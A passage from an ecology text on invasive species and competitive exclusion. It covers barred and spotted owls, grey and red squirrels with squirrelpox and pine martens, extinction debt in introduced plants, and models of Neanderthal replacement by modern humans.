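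Animal welfare groups sued to stop the cull of barred owls. They argue that owls from surrounding forests will replace the dead ones, so the killing will never end, and that people should not punish a native North American bird for extending its range. They also put the cost at about 1.35 billion dollars, which assumes that the whole plan will cost as much per owl as an early contract, some 3,000 dollars. Many conservationists reply that people helped the barred owl spread and that the spotted owl will disappear from most of its range without removals. Part of the timber industry also supports the cull, because further decline of the spotted owl could lead to new limits on logging.

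In 2025 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced a resolution to cancel the plan, but the Senate rejected it in October by 72 votes to 25. Federal support has still been uneven. Earlier that year, the government cancelled grants worth more than a million dollars for barred owl work in California.

The 2021 experiment resolves only part of this argument. It shows that removal works in areas where shooters keep returning, but those areas were small compared with the range of the northern spotted owl, and nobody has yet shown that agencies can keep up the effort over millions of hectares for decades. Measurements of population growth also cannot settle the moral question of whether it is right to kill one owl species to save another.

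### How grey squirrels replaced red squirrels

Grey squirrels (*Sciurus carolinensis*) come from eastern North America. According to *Interactions between native and invasive species* (2023), a review of research on grey and red squirrels, four greys were released at Henbury Park in Cheshire in 1876. At least eight more imports from North America followed, along with about 19 transfers within Britain and Ireland. Ireland's greys descend from six pairs that arrived from England in 1911. By the mid-1980s greys occupied mainland central and southern England, Wales and the Central Lowlands of Scotland, and the native red squirrel (*S. vulgaris*) had disappeared from most of that area. A 2018 assessment for the Mammal Society estimated that Great Britain had 287,000 reds and 2.7 million greys.

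Bell (2010), in *Mathematical Models Assessing the Importance of Disease on Ecological Invasions*, notes that in 1932 the zoologist Middleton, who studied the spread of grey squirrels, rejected them as the cause of the red squirrels' decline. Ecologists changed their minds as reds kept disappearing wherever greys arrived, and most then blamed competition for food.

Greys have several advantages over reds in broadleaf woods. They weigh about twice as much, put on more fat in autumn and digest acorns well. When researchers fed captive squirrels only acorns, the greys thrived, but the reds digested them poorly and several died. An oak wood therefore gives greys a large food supply that reds barely use. This leaves reds with less of the hazelnuts and other seeds that both species eat, as in Chesson's example of extra food for one competitor.

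Red and grey squirrels overlap heavily in their use of habitat. Their choice of trees overlapped by about 70 per cent in Italian broadleaf woods and 75 per cent in an English conifer plantation. Unlike the owls, the squirrels seldom fight each other. In Italy, reds rarely interacted with greys, were active at the same times and avoided them no more than they avoided other reds. On this evidence, the review dismisses interference as a cause of the replacement. The English study is less clear, because the reds there seemed to avoid the stand of Scots pine with the best seed crop and the most greys.

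That study, *Interspecific effects of grey squirrels* (Wauters, Lurz and Gurnell, 2000), compared a plantation that had both species with one that had only reds. Adult reds survived and bred about equally well in both. But only 13 per cent of young reds joined the population where there were greys, compared with 50 per cent where there were none, and young reds grew less. The review gives 12 and 26 per cent for a similar comparison in Italy. Population density was nearly the same in the two plantations, so counting only adult reds would have shown little sign of trouble. A population can look healthy for several years before it collapses when too few young animals replace the adults that die or leave.

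Theft may explain part of this effect. Both squirrels bury nuts in autumn and dig them up in winter and spring. In Italy, reds recovered 99.8 per cent of the energy they had buried at a site without greys, but only 66 per cent at a site with them. Wauters, Tosi and Gurnell, in *Interspecific competition in tree squirrels*, found that the more a red's core area overlapped with those of greys, the less it weighed in spring. Overlap with other reds had no such effect. Lighter females may breed less in summer, and only about 20 per cent of female reds bred in summer where greys were present, compared with about 50 per cent elsewhere. These studies compare a few sites that may differ in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than that from the owl experiment. But when researchers removed greys from some Italian woods, stress hormone levels in the reds' droppings fell within two months, which supports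 part of this evidence.

### Squirrelpox and apparent competition

The ecologist Robert Holt gave apparent competition, the harm that one species does another through a shared enemy, its name in 1977, because a census would show one species declining as the other increased, just as if they were competing. A simple model shows how it works. Suppose an enemy with population P kills each individual of a species at the rate c·P, and the species would otherwise grow at the rate r:

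dN/dt = N·(r − c·P)

A species' population holds steady when the number of enemies, P, equals r/c. If species 1 has r = 1 and c = 0.1, it can withstand 10 enemies. If species 2 has r = 0.6 and c = 0.2, it can withstand only 3. An enemy that lives on species 1 will increase until there are 10, and species 2 will then die out. The species that can withstand more enemies wins, just as the species with the lower R* wins when species compete for a single resource.

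The squirrelpox virus, which probably came from North America with grey squirrels, threatens red squirrels. *Parapoxvirus causes a deleterious disease in red squirrels* (Tompkins, Sainsbury and colleagues, 2002) reports that captive reds became severely ill when infected, while greys showed no symptoms. Infected reds usually die within about two weeks of developing sores. Greys can carry the virus for months, and in many populations more than half have antibodies to it.

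Tompkins, White and Boots (2003), in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*, combined competition and infection in one model. Ecologists had given the disease little weight because people had seldom seen sick reds. According to University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University's *Mathematical modelling drives conservation efforts and policy to prevent squirrelpox spread*, the model predicted that few squirrels would be infected at any moment even while the virus was having a large effect on the population. Infected reds die quickly, which is why people seldom saw sick ones.

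Howell, White and colleagues (2024) reran the 2003 model in *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion*. In a wood that could support 60 red or 80 grey squirrels per square kilometre, greys replaced reds in about 15 years by competition alone and in about 7 years with squirrelpox virus. In other models the virus speeds up replacement much more, by up to 25 times, so the size of its effect is less certain than the direction.

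The model's figures also allow a calculation of niche overlap. Each grey uses as much of the reds' resources as 1.6 reds, and each red uses as much of the greys' resources as 0.61 greys. Niche overlap ρ is the square root of 1.6 × 0.61, which is 0.99, so the species can coexist only if their fitness ratio lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The type of wood determines which side of that narrow range they fall on:

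| Woodland | Reds it supports per km² | Greys it supports per km² | Fitness ratio, grey to red | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly broadleaf | 60 | 80 | 2.16 | grey |
| Conifer | 23 | 10 | 0.70 | red |

Overlap is the same in both woods, but a different species wins in each. The overlap of 0.99 comes from the model's assumptions, because 0.61 is close to 1/1.6, which amounts to treating the two squirrels as if they ate a single food supply, as Gause did with his *Paramecium*. Real overlap is probably lower. Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003), in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues*, studied a Scottish forest where the two had lived together for up to 30 years. Greys favoured the strips of mixed woodland along streams and reds favoured Norway spruce, but their overall overlap was still 77 per cent.

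Conifer forests also protect reds from the virus. Howell and colleagues calculated that the virus needs about 32 reds per square kilometre to keep spreading among them, more than a conifer forest usually supports. In their simulations, reds disappeared when conifer and mixed woods alternated in squares 2 kilometres wide, but survived in a conifer block 10 kilometres wide, though in a smaller area when the virus was present.

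Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014), in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox*, measured the effect of an outbreak of the virus on the Merseyside coast. They used counts of live squirrels from 2002 to 2012 and examined 448 dead reds. The population fell by 87 per cent between autumn 2007 and March 2009, when most of the infected bodies appeared. From antibodies in the survivors' blood, they estimated that about 8 per cent of exposed reds had lived. Infected greys seemed to start outbreaks, with reds then passing the virus to one another.

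They found little sign that the density of greys affected reds directly. This is a weak test of competition, however, because wardens had been killing greys in the area for years and few remained. Northern Italy provides a better test because its greys do not carry squirrelpox. Between 1970 and 2010, reds disappeared from 62 per cent of the map squares within the area that greys had colonised around Turin. Competition can therefore displace reds without the virus, though it may not have been the only cause there, because Italian greys have also passed reds an intestinal worm that lowers their survival.

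### The return of the pine marten

In the experiments on Park's beetles, a parasite determined which competitor won. In a forest, a predator can do the same, and can favour the native species. The pine marten (*Martes martes*), a relative of the weasel that hunts in trees and on the ground, had disappeared from most of Britain and Ireland by the early twentieth century. In its absence, grey squirrels spread at between 0.1 and 13 kilometres a year, according to *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*. Martens have since recovered in Ireland and Scotland. Between surveys of Ireland in 2007 and 2019, the martens' range grew by 205 per cent and the red squirrels' by 51 per cent, while the greys' shrank by 41 per cent. Greys disappeared from 85 per cent of the 10-kilometre squares they had shared with martens in 2007.

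Two ranges can change together for unrelated reasons, so Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, looked for a relationship on a finer scale. They set out 223 baited boxes in three regions of Scotland that martens had recolonised at different times. Glue strips in the boxes caught hairs, and DNA from the hairs identified 42 martens. From this they estimated how heavily martens used each part of the woods. Grey squirrels were almost absent where martens were most active, while red squirrels were more likely to be present there. The study did not remove or release any martens, and Sheehy and colleagues acknowledge that its evidence is correlative.

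The squirrels' behaviour suggests why martens affect them differently. Where martens were active, reds visited the boxes less often and greys visited them more. Of the two species, only reds evolved alongside martens. In Ireland, 15.6 per cent of marten droppings contained remains of greys and 2.5 per cent contained remains of reds. In Holt's terms, reds can withstand more martens than greys can. But martens eat many kinds of food and do not depend on squirrels, so reds do not harm greys by feeding the martens, as they would in the classic form of apparent competition.

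A later study, *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions*, found that martens suppressed grey squirrels in every habitat, but that red squirrels in commercial conifer plantations were less likely to occur where martens were present. These simplified forests may offer reds few places to hide. This complicates conservation because reds compete best with greys in conifer plantations. The study still concluded that the benefit of suppressing greys far outweighs the loss.

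### Speed and reversal

Measured overlap in the use of woodland was high for both pairs of species. This was a reasonable sign that the newcomer would displace the native one, but it did not show how. The two owls had quite different diets, and the barred owl did much of its harm by holding territory. The squirrels rarely fought, but greys took food that young reds needed and carried a virus that killed adult reds.

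The mechanism also affects how much time conservationists have. At a loss of 12.1 per cent a year, a population of spotted owls falls to a tenth of its size in about 18 years. Red squirrels that face only competition may last about as long, or decades in a large conifer forest, but one outbreak of squirrelpox can kill most of them in 18 months. Introductions seldom cause extinction, and neither native species is extinct, but both have lost most of their former range or numbers.

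Red squirrels recover faster than spotted owls once disease or competition eases. At one Merseyside site their numbers grew 2.6-fold in the year after a squirrelpox epidemic. On the Welsh island of Anglesey, where conservationists eradicated grey squirrels and released more reds, the red population grew from about 40 in the late 1990s to several hundred. Spotted owls breed slowly and may not nest every year, so removing barred owls has at most stopped their decline so far.

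Removal of barred owls and grey squirrels has to continue unless the sea or some other barrier keeps them out. Greys can return to a cleared wood in as little as three months, and *Conservation management within strongholds in the face of disease* reports that in its model the native population dies out if nobody controls the invader. Martens remove greys without funding, and ecologists know of no predator that does the same to barred owls. But martens have not settled in towns, where greys thrive in parks and gardens, so greys will probably keep moving from towns into nearby woods even where martens have returned.

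## Introduced plants: many newcomers, few extinctions

Ecologists study spotted owls and red squirrels because newcomers were displacing them. To find out how often a competing newcomer eliminates a resident species, they must also count the newcomers that settled without eliminating any. The best counts come from island plants, because islands have clear boundaries, botanists have listed their floras for two centuries, and people have brought in thousands of foreign species for gardens, crops and pasture.

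### Counting plants on islands

In 2002 the American ecologists Dov Sax, Steven Gaines and James Brown compared the number of native species that had disappeared from oceanic islands with the number of foreign species that had naturalised there, meaning that they reproduced and spread without human help. For land birds the two numbers were roughly equal. For ferns, conifers and flowering plants, far more species had naturalised than had disappeared, and the number of plant species on the islands had about doubled.

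The imbalance is especially large in New Zealand. Zimmer (2008), reporting in the *New York Times* on a later paper by Sax and Gaines, wrote that 22,000 foreign plants grew there, mostly in gardens and on farms, and that 2,069 had naturalised. The country has about 2,065 native plant species, so one-for-one replacement would have eliminated them all. Sax and Gaines could find only three documented extinctions, a loss of 0.15 per cent, or one native for every 690 naturalised species.

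These numbers don't measure how likely a newcomer is to eliminate a native competitor. Many naturalised plants live along roads and in pasture, where most native plants don't grow, so the number of newcomers and natives that actually compete is unknown. Extinction also comes late in a species' decline. An official assessment in 2017 listed about 400 New Zealand plants as threatened, though competitors are only one of the threats. Hawaii has lost far more native plants than New Zealand, but goats, pigs and land clearance did much of the damage there.

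Sax and Gaines also asked whether islands had little room left for new plant species, so that later arrivals could establish themselves only by displacing others. Across oceanic islands, the number of naturalised plant species had come close to the number of natives, which might have indicated a limit. But historical records showed naturalised species still accumulating at a steady rate on many islands, with no sign of levelling off.

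Introduced predators have caused many more extinctions than introduced plants. Sax and Gaines attributed about four fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to introduced species to predators such as foxes, cats and rats. Sax argued that a predator can eat its prey everywhere the prey lives, whereas a competitor can eliminate a species only if it is the better competitor everywhere that species lives.

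### The case that competition rarely causes extinction

The American ecologist Davis argued in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction compared with habitat loss and enemies, whether worldwide, in groups of communities linked by migration, or even in most single communities. He suggested that examples may be scarce because competition works too slowly for anyone to have seen its final result, or because it is less dangerous. Jessica Gurevitch and Dianna Padilla reached a similar view in 2004, calling the general claim that alien species play a widespread role in extinctions "too unspecific to be either accurate or useful".

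A newcomer may also dominate without being the better competitor. Annual grasses and herbs from the Mediterranean have replaced native perennial grasses over some 9 million hectares of California. In 2003 Eric Seabloom and colleagues reported that when they sowed the native grasses back into such grassland, the natives, once established, greatly reduced the annuals' numbers and seed production. The natives had the lower R*, since they could live on less soil water, nitrate and light than the annuals. The annuals probably held the land because disturbance had removed the natives, which were now so rare that few of their seeds reached it.

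Removal experiments also give mixed results. In a study published in 2005, Andrew MacDougall and Roy Turkington mowed or weeded out the two dominant introduced grasses in an oak savanna in British Columbia. Many other plants then grew or reproduced better, so competition had been holding them back, but 36 of the 79 species did not respond or did worse. The number of species missing from an invaded place can therefore overstate how many the invader excluded, since fire suppression, farming or a lack of seed may account for some of the absences.

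### The 2023 assessment

The strongest evidence for the opposite view seems to come from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) found that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Reviewers sometimes confuse the two figures. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*, for example, gives 16 per cent as the share to which invaders contributed.

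These figures cover animals as well as plants, and predators, grazers and diseases as well as competitors. They also cover only past extinctions, not the share of introductions that led to one. Roy and colleagues estimated that more than 37,000 alien species have become established, and found evidence of harm for about 3,500. Among the plants, they found such evidence for 6 per cent, although nobody has studied most of the others closely. So invasive species can be a leading cause of extinction even if very few introductions lead to one.

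According to IPBES's *Biological invasions on islands*, competition accounts for 24 per cent of the ways in which invaders harm native species, second only to changes in ecosystem properties, at 27 per cent. The figure counts any decline as harm, so it does not conflict with Davis's claim about extinction.

*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, a 2020 review, lists invasive species among the causes for 39 of 153 plant extinctions. That is an upper limit for extinctions involving competition, because it includes plants that introduced animals ate. The list is far from complete. A 2019 survey by Aelys Humphreys and colleagues found 571 extinct seed plants, though the causes of many of those extinctions are unknown.

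More recently, Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) analysed 912 plant and animal extinctions from the past 500 years. Most happened on islands, often because of invasive species, while habitat loss was the main cause on continents. Extinctions of plants and land vertebrates have slowed over the past century. This is evidence against a wave of plant extinctions so far, but one could still come if competition takes centuries to eliminate species.

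### Local exclusion, range loss and extinction

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for losses of very different sizes. Local exclusion removes a species from a single site. Range loss removes it from many sites while it survives elsewhere, as has happened to spotted owls and red squirrels. Global extinction is the loss of every individual everywhere. According to Green Network Asia's *The Threat of Invasive Alien Species*, Aníbal Pauchard, a co-chair of the IPBES assessment, said that at least 218 invasive species had caused more than 1,200 local extinctions.

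*Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) divides a plant's decline into six thresholds. Seeds complicate the matter because they can keep a species alive in the soil after its last visible plant has died.

| Threshold | State of the native plant | Scale of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deaths exceed births and net immigration | A population shrinks |
| 2 | No living plants in one or more populations, but seeds remain in the soil | Local, possibly reversible |
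| 3 | One or more populations gone, seeds included | Local |
| 4 | No living plants anywhere, but some seeds remain in the soil | Whole range, possibly reversible |
| 5 | Gone from the wild, but alive in gardens or seed stores | Whole range |
| 6 | No plants or seeds anywhere | Global extinction |

Downey and Richardson accept that no plant extinction can be attributed entirely or directly to introduced plants. They argue that these plants have still pushed many natives across the earlier thresholds, mainly the first two, and that conservationists should measure these crossings. Some seeds may survive in the soil for more than 400 years, so botanists can rarely be sure that a species has crossed the later thresholds.

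One of their examples comes from New Zealand, where the European climber *Clematis vitalba* smothers native forest. After 26 years of invasion at one site, botanists could not find 24 per cent of the native species previously recorded there. The missing species included 37 per cent of herbs, 24 per cent of shrubs and small trees, 21 per cent of ferns and 9 per cent of vines, but no tall trees. One forest could therefore lose about a quarter of its native plant species in a country that had recorded only three native plant extinctions. This counts against Davis's claim about single communities, although some of the missing plants may have disappeared for other reasons or escaped notice.

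An invader's effect may also be small until it becomes abundant. Downey and Richardson cite a study of the shrub *Lantana camara* in Australia in which ferns declined once lantana covered about 30 per cent of the ground. Herbs and vines tolerated more cover, and trees and shrubs showed no threshold. A survey early in an invasion could therefore find no harm to species that later disappear from the site.

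The weak point of the framework is the idea of a trajectory, because a plant that has crossed the second threshold need not continue to the sixth. It may lose the sites where the newcomer competes better and hold the rest indefinitely, as the crustacean *Gammarus deubeni* has done in brackish water. Stellenbosch University's *Alien plant invasions as a threat to native plant species* quotes Richardson's view that probably hundreds of species are close to functional extinction, with too few plants left to sustain themselves. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has counted the species.

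### How refuges prevent extinction

Native plants often persist in places that do not suit their competitors. *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded* describes such refuges in California on serpentine soils, which are poor in nutrients and contain toxic amounts of nickel and chromium. At one reserve, native species outnumbered introduced ones on isolated rocky hummocks, while the reverse was true in the surrounding grassland. The poor, shallow soil of the hummocks shifts the fitness ratio in the natives' favour.

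A single refuge may be too small to keep a species alive for long. A drought or a run of bad luck can kill every plant on a hummock, and the species returns only if seeds arrive from another one. Richard Levins, who worked with MacArthur on limiting similarity, published a simple model of this in 1969. With refuges added, it reads:

dp/dt = c·p·(h − p) − e·p

Here p is the share of all patches of ground that the species occupies, and h is the share in which it can live. Each population has a chance e of dying out in a year, and c is the yearly rate at which it would found new ones if every other patch were suitable and empty. The gains and losses balance when

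p = h − e/c

so the species persists only if h is greater than e/c. The following table applies the formula to a landscape of 1,000 patches, with figures invented for illustration.

| Landscape | Suitable patches | e | c | Suitable patches needed | Patches occupied in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | more than 200 | 800 |
| Refuges only | 300 | 0.02 | 0.10 | more than 200 | 100 |
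| Smaller refuges, fewer seeds crossing | 300 | 0.03 | 0.05 | more than 600 | 0 |

In the second landscape, the newcomer has excluded the native from all 700 patches where the newcomer does well, but the native survives in 100 of the other 300. The third landscape has as many refuges, but each holds a smaller population that dies out more often, and fewer seeds cross the ground between refuges. The native can therefore disappear from the landscape even if it outcompetes the newcomer in every refuge.

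The native would disappear slowly. According to the equation for the third landscape, if it occupies 240 of the refuges at the start, it would occupy about 80 after 50 years, 33 after a century and 7 after two centuries. The last population would die out after roughly 330 years. Until then, a botanist could think the native and the newcomer were coexisting.

### Extinction debt

An extinction debt is the set of future extinctions that past changes have already made inevitable. In *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, Gilbert and Levine (2013) looked for one in a Californian grassland that European grasses had invaded. According to the University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, native plants in invaded ecosystems often survive only in patchy, marginal habitats. Gilbert and Levine tested whether such patches could sustain them indefinitely by combining field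 measurements with a method for judging whether a network of linked populations can last.

Gilbert and Levine concluded that the invasion had made the natives much less likely to persist. As in the third landscape above, the grasses had made it harder for seeds to travel between refuges and had shrunk the refuges themselves, which lowered native seed production and raised the rate of local extinction. Even where the model predicted certain extinction, it could take hundreds of years. They inferred that in many parts of the world too little time has passed since the invasions for their full effect to show.

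This is the main reply to Davis and to the island counts, and it develops a possibility that Davis raised himself. It fits what botanists know about long-lived plants. The kauri, one of New Zealand's largest trees, can live for more than 600 years, and most of the country's foreign plants arrived within the past two centuries. Even if a competitor had stopped every kauri seedling from growing since then, many of the old trees would still be alive.

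A low count of extinctions fits both views, because competition may rarely cause extinction or may cause many extinctions that have yet to happen. Gilbert and Levine based their forecast on measurements of real patches, so it does more than explain away the low count, but nobody can check it for centuries. It also assumes that the landscape and the competitors stay much as they are. Drought or disease could bring extinction sooner, while evolution, a new enemy of the grasses or people sowing native seed could prevent it.

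Researchers can test for an extinction debt indirectly by checking whether the species in a place match its present or past conditions. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports such a test in 147 remnants of European grassland. The number of specialised, long-lived plant species in a remnant depended more on the past landscape than on the current one, which suggests that some of these species would eventually die out there. Specialised, short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years. The study shows that plants can take decades to respond to habitat loss, but not that introduced competitors have the same delayed effect.

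### A native that beat the newcomer

Introduced plants can also lose out to native ones. Sea blush (*Plectritis congesta*) is a native annual of the oak savannas of coastal British Columbia. Corn salad (*Valerianella locusta*), a close relative from Eurasia, had reached the region by the 1880s. The two look alike and grow at the same time of year. Johnson and Williams (2020), in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, noticed that both were common in the same meadows but rarely grew side by side. They counted plants in 70 one-square-metre plots and 140 smaller ones at two sites on Vancouver Island, and found that where one species was abundant, the other tended to be scarce.

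To test whether competition was the cause, they also grew the plants in potting soil. Each pot held one central plant with 0, 4, 10 or 20 neighbours, either of its own species or of the other. One set of pots received ample water and the other received less. They calculated niche overlap and the fitness ratio from the seeds of the central plants, using much the same method ecologists had used for Californian and Spanish annuals.

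| | Wet pots | Dry pots |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per sea blush plant without neighbours | 391 | 366 |
| Seeds per corn salad plant without neighbours | 327 | 650 |
| Niche overlap | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Fitness ratio, corn salad to sea blush | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Yearly growth of sea blush when rare | 2.08 | 1.43 |
| Yearly growth of corn salad when rare | 0.74 | 0.99 |

Growth when rare is a yearly multiple, so a value below 1 means decline. To coexist with sea blush, corn salad would need a fitness ratio above the niche overlap. Its ratio is well below the overlap in wet soil and just below it in dry soil. In dry pots without neighbours, corn salad made nearly twice as many seeds as sea blush, but crowding harmed it so much more that it lost this advantage. Niche overlap is about the same in both treatments, but the size of the advantage held by sea blush, the native, depends on the water.

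The forecast for dry soil is so close to a tie that coexistence is within its margin of error, and the dry pots were closer than the wet ones to the average moisture in the field. The field data tend to agree with the experiment. Johnson and Williams estimated seed production from the size of wild plants and found that corn salad produced fewer seeds where it had more sea blush around it. Neither species measurably harmed sea blush. But no one has observed sea blush eliminating a patch of corn salad, and the model leaves out the large introduced perennial grasses that probably exclude both species from the deepest, wettest soils. Native plants now make up less than a tenth of the plant cover in these savannas, so sea blush is losing ground to other introduced plants even though it outcompetes corn salad.

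Corn salad has nevertheless persisted there for more than a century, and Johnson and Williams suggest that patchy soil explains why. Moisture varies considerably within a single square metre. Sea blush sets fewer seeds in shallow soil than in deep soil, while corn salad does about equally well in both. Most sea blush seeds fall within 10 centimetres of the parent, so the native is slow to reach every gap. If the driest spots let corn salad replace itself, they could supply seeds to the rest of the meadow, as the Californian hummocks do for natives. In the dry pots, corn salad was only one hundredth short of replacing itself, and the region's summers will probably become warmer and drier.

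## Neanderthals and modern humans

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans (*H. sapiens*), who evolved in Africa, spread into Europe a few thousand years before that. The two hunted similar animals in the same regions, so competitive exclusion is an obvious explanation for the loss of the Neanderthals. Researchers can't test it by removing one species, as Connell did with barnacles, so they have to rely on archaeological sites, bones and DNA. Several quite different explanations fit much of this evidence.

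### When and where they overlapped

After 40,000 years, so little radiocarbon remains in a bone that a trace of newer carbon, from soil or museum varnish, can make it look thousands of years too young. *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans* (2011), which modelled competition between the two species, still described them as sharing Europe for at least 15,000 years and Neanderthals as surviving until about 25,000 years ago. In 2014 Tom Higham and colleagues published new dates for sites from Spain to Russia, using better methods to remove contamination, and concluded that Neanderthals died out between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago.

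*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) puts modern humans in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, which gives an overlap with Neanderthals of about 7,000 years. But two populations can share a continent for that long and rarely meet. In Belgium, dates for bone tools suggest that Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived. In southern Italy, modern humans appeared 44,000 to 43,000 years ago and the last Neanderthals date to about 43,000 years ago, so *The Human Remains From the MIS 6 Site of Grotta Del Poggio* (2025) concludes that the two overlapped little, if at all. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) dates the last Neanderthals in southern Spain to about 36,000 years ago, but *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) treats that date as uncertain.

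Neanderthals and modern humans certainly met somewhere, because they had children together. One recent estimate dates most of that interbreeding to between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago, and another to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago.

### Shared prey

The proportion of nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen, in bone protein rises with each step up the food chain. Neanderthals have values at least as high as those of wolves and hyenas, and they got most of their protein from large plant-eating animals. In 2019 Christoph Wißing and colleagues compared Neanderthals and early modern humans from two Belgian caves, Goyet and Spy, and found that both had relied on the same prey, mainly mammoth and reindeer. Discarded animal bones from Grotte XVI, a cave in south-western France, also suggest that the two groups hunted similar prey. Donald Grayson and Françoise Delpech reported in 2003 that the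 mix of hoofed animals there changed with the climate, and that they saw no separate change when modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

The modern humans at Goyet lived several thousand years after the last Neanderthals there, so the two never competed for those herds. Nitrogen isotopes are also a poor guide to plant foods, because plants contain less protein than meat. Some early modern humans elsewhere seem to have eaten fish, which Neanderthals rarely ate, according to isotope evidence. Fish may have mattered in a bad year, as hard-to-reach insects do for warblers.

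### Banks and the shrinking Neanderthal range

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate the effects of climate and competition. They selected sites with reliable radiocarbon dates and assigned each to a species by its stone tools. They then used climate simulations for three phases and a computer program to search for the combinations of temperature, rainfall and terrain that distinguished the occupied places from the rest of Europe.

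| Phase, years ago | Climate | Neanderthals: mean annual temperature and rainfall | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43,300–40,200 | Mild spells with brief cooling | −1 to 12 °C, under 1,095 mm | Slightly narrower temperatures, similar rainfall |
| 40,200–38,600 | Very cold, and dry in the south | 0 to 10 °C, under 730 mm | Similar |
| 38,600–36,500 | Mild and moist | 6 to 14 °C, under 730 mm | 0 to 15 °C, under 1,095 mm |

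In the first two phases the niches overlapped broadly. In the third, modern humans occupied most of central and southern Europe, and Neanderthals remained only in the Mediterranean region. To test whether climate had caused this, Banks and colleagues took the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the cold second phase and mapped where those conditions occurred in the mild third phase. The suitable area was much larger than the area Neanderthals used, so Banks and colleagues concluded that the expansion of modern humans had confined them.

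The argument depends on Neanderthals having kept the same niche between phases, and the evidence for that is weak. Only five Neanderthal sites date to the last phase. The projection correctly placed three or four of them, depending on how strictly one reads the map, and a result at least that good would occur by chance 6 to 14 per cent of the time. Banks and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as significant at the 5 per cent level.

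The dates are a bigger problem, because current evidence suggests that Neanderthals had vanished from nearly all of Europe before the third phase began. Their apparent retreat to the Mediterranean may therefore come from a few bones whose dates are too young. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Goyet, where contamination probably explains radiocarbon ages of around 37,000 years. Banks and colleagues also counted the Bohunician, a style of stone tool, as Neanderthal, but many archaeologists now attribute it to modern humans.

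Even with perfect dates, the method infers competition by ruling out other causes. The evolutionary ecologist Clive Finlayson made this criticism of a later study, which used volcanic ash to rule out an eruption and climate as causes of the Neanderthals' extinction. According to Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, he called competition "the default argument" and asked for direct evidence of it.

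### A small group with better skills

Modern humans needed some advantage to exclude Neanderthals by competition, and many archaeologists think it was cultural. Others see no substantial difference in technology or intelligence. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) asked whether a cultural lead alone could let a small incoming group displace a larger resident population of equal ability.

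They adapted the Lotka–Volterra equations so that the number of people the land can support depends on culture. In a later version, by Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals by modern*, humans, the equation for the Neanderthals is

dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + b12·N2)/M1)

N1 and N2 are the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans, and r1 is the Neanderthals' growth rate when food is plentiful. b12 is the harm one modern human does to Neanderthals, relative to the harm one Neanderthal does to them. M1 is the number of Neanderthals the land can support. It jumps from a low value to a high one when enough Neanderthals have some useful skill, such as making small stone blades. People lose skills and invent new ones, and larger populations invent more, so a large population keeps the skills it needs to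 stay large and a small one stays small.

In a hypothetical example, the land supports 100 people of either species without the skills and 300 with them, a population must exceed 150 to keep the skills permanently, and both competition coefficients are 0.5. Niche overlap ρ is then 0.5, so the species coexist as long as neither is more than twice as fit as the other. If neither has the skills, each population settles at about 67. If only modern humans have them, they are three times as fit (300/100), and the Neanderthals die out.

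Suppose ten skilled modern humans arrive among 100 Neanderthals. With a maximum growth rate of 2 per cent a year, their population passes 150 within about 215 years, and they can then maintain the skills themselves. If they lose the skills before that, they fall back to 67 and the two species coexist. This is why Gilpin and colleagues found that a smaller population is more likely to exclude a larger one when populations grow faster than culture changes. In the ordinary Lotka–Volterra model, starting conditions decide the winner only when overlap exceeds 1, but here they matter at an overlap of one half.

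The model shows that a cultural lead could have been enough for modern humans to displace Neanderthals, but not whether they had one. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) quotes Marcus Feldman, who led the team, as presuming that there was also "a lot of violence going on at that time", but this suggestion of interference competition is a guess.

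### Replacement without an advantage

Feldman also helped build a model in which modern humans replace Neanderthals without being better at anything. In Kolodny and Feldman (2017), *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Europe holds a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out at random and an offshoot of another takes its territory, much as one tree replaces another in Hubbell's neutral model of forests. Occasionally the offshoot comes from Africa. In Chesson's terms, niche overlap is complete and the fitness ratio is 1.

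In simulations where bands migrate only out of Africa, modern humans always take over in the end. If modern humans die out in Europe, more arrive later, but once the Neanderthals die out, no others can arrive to replace them. The result is similar when bands also leave Europe, provided that Africa has many more people. With ten times as many bands in Africa, Neanderthals win only about one simulation in ten, even when each European band is ten times as likely to send out migrants as each African one.

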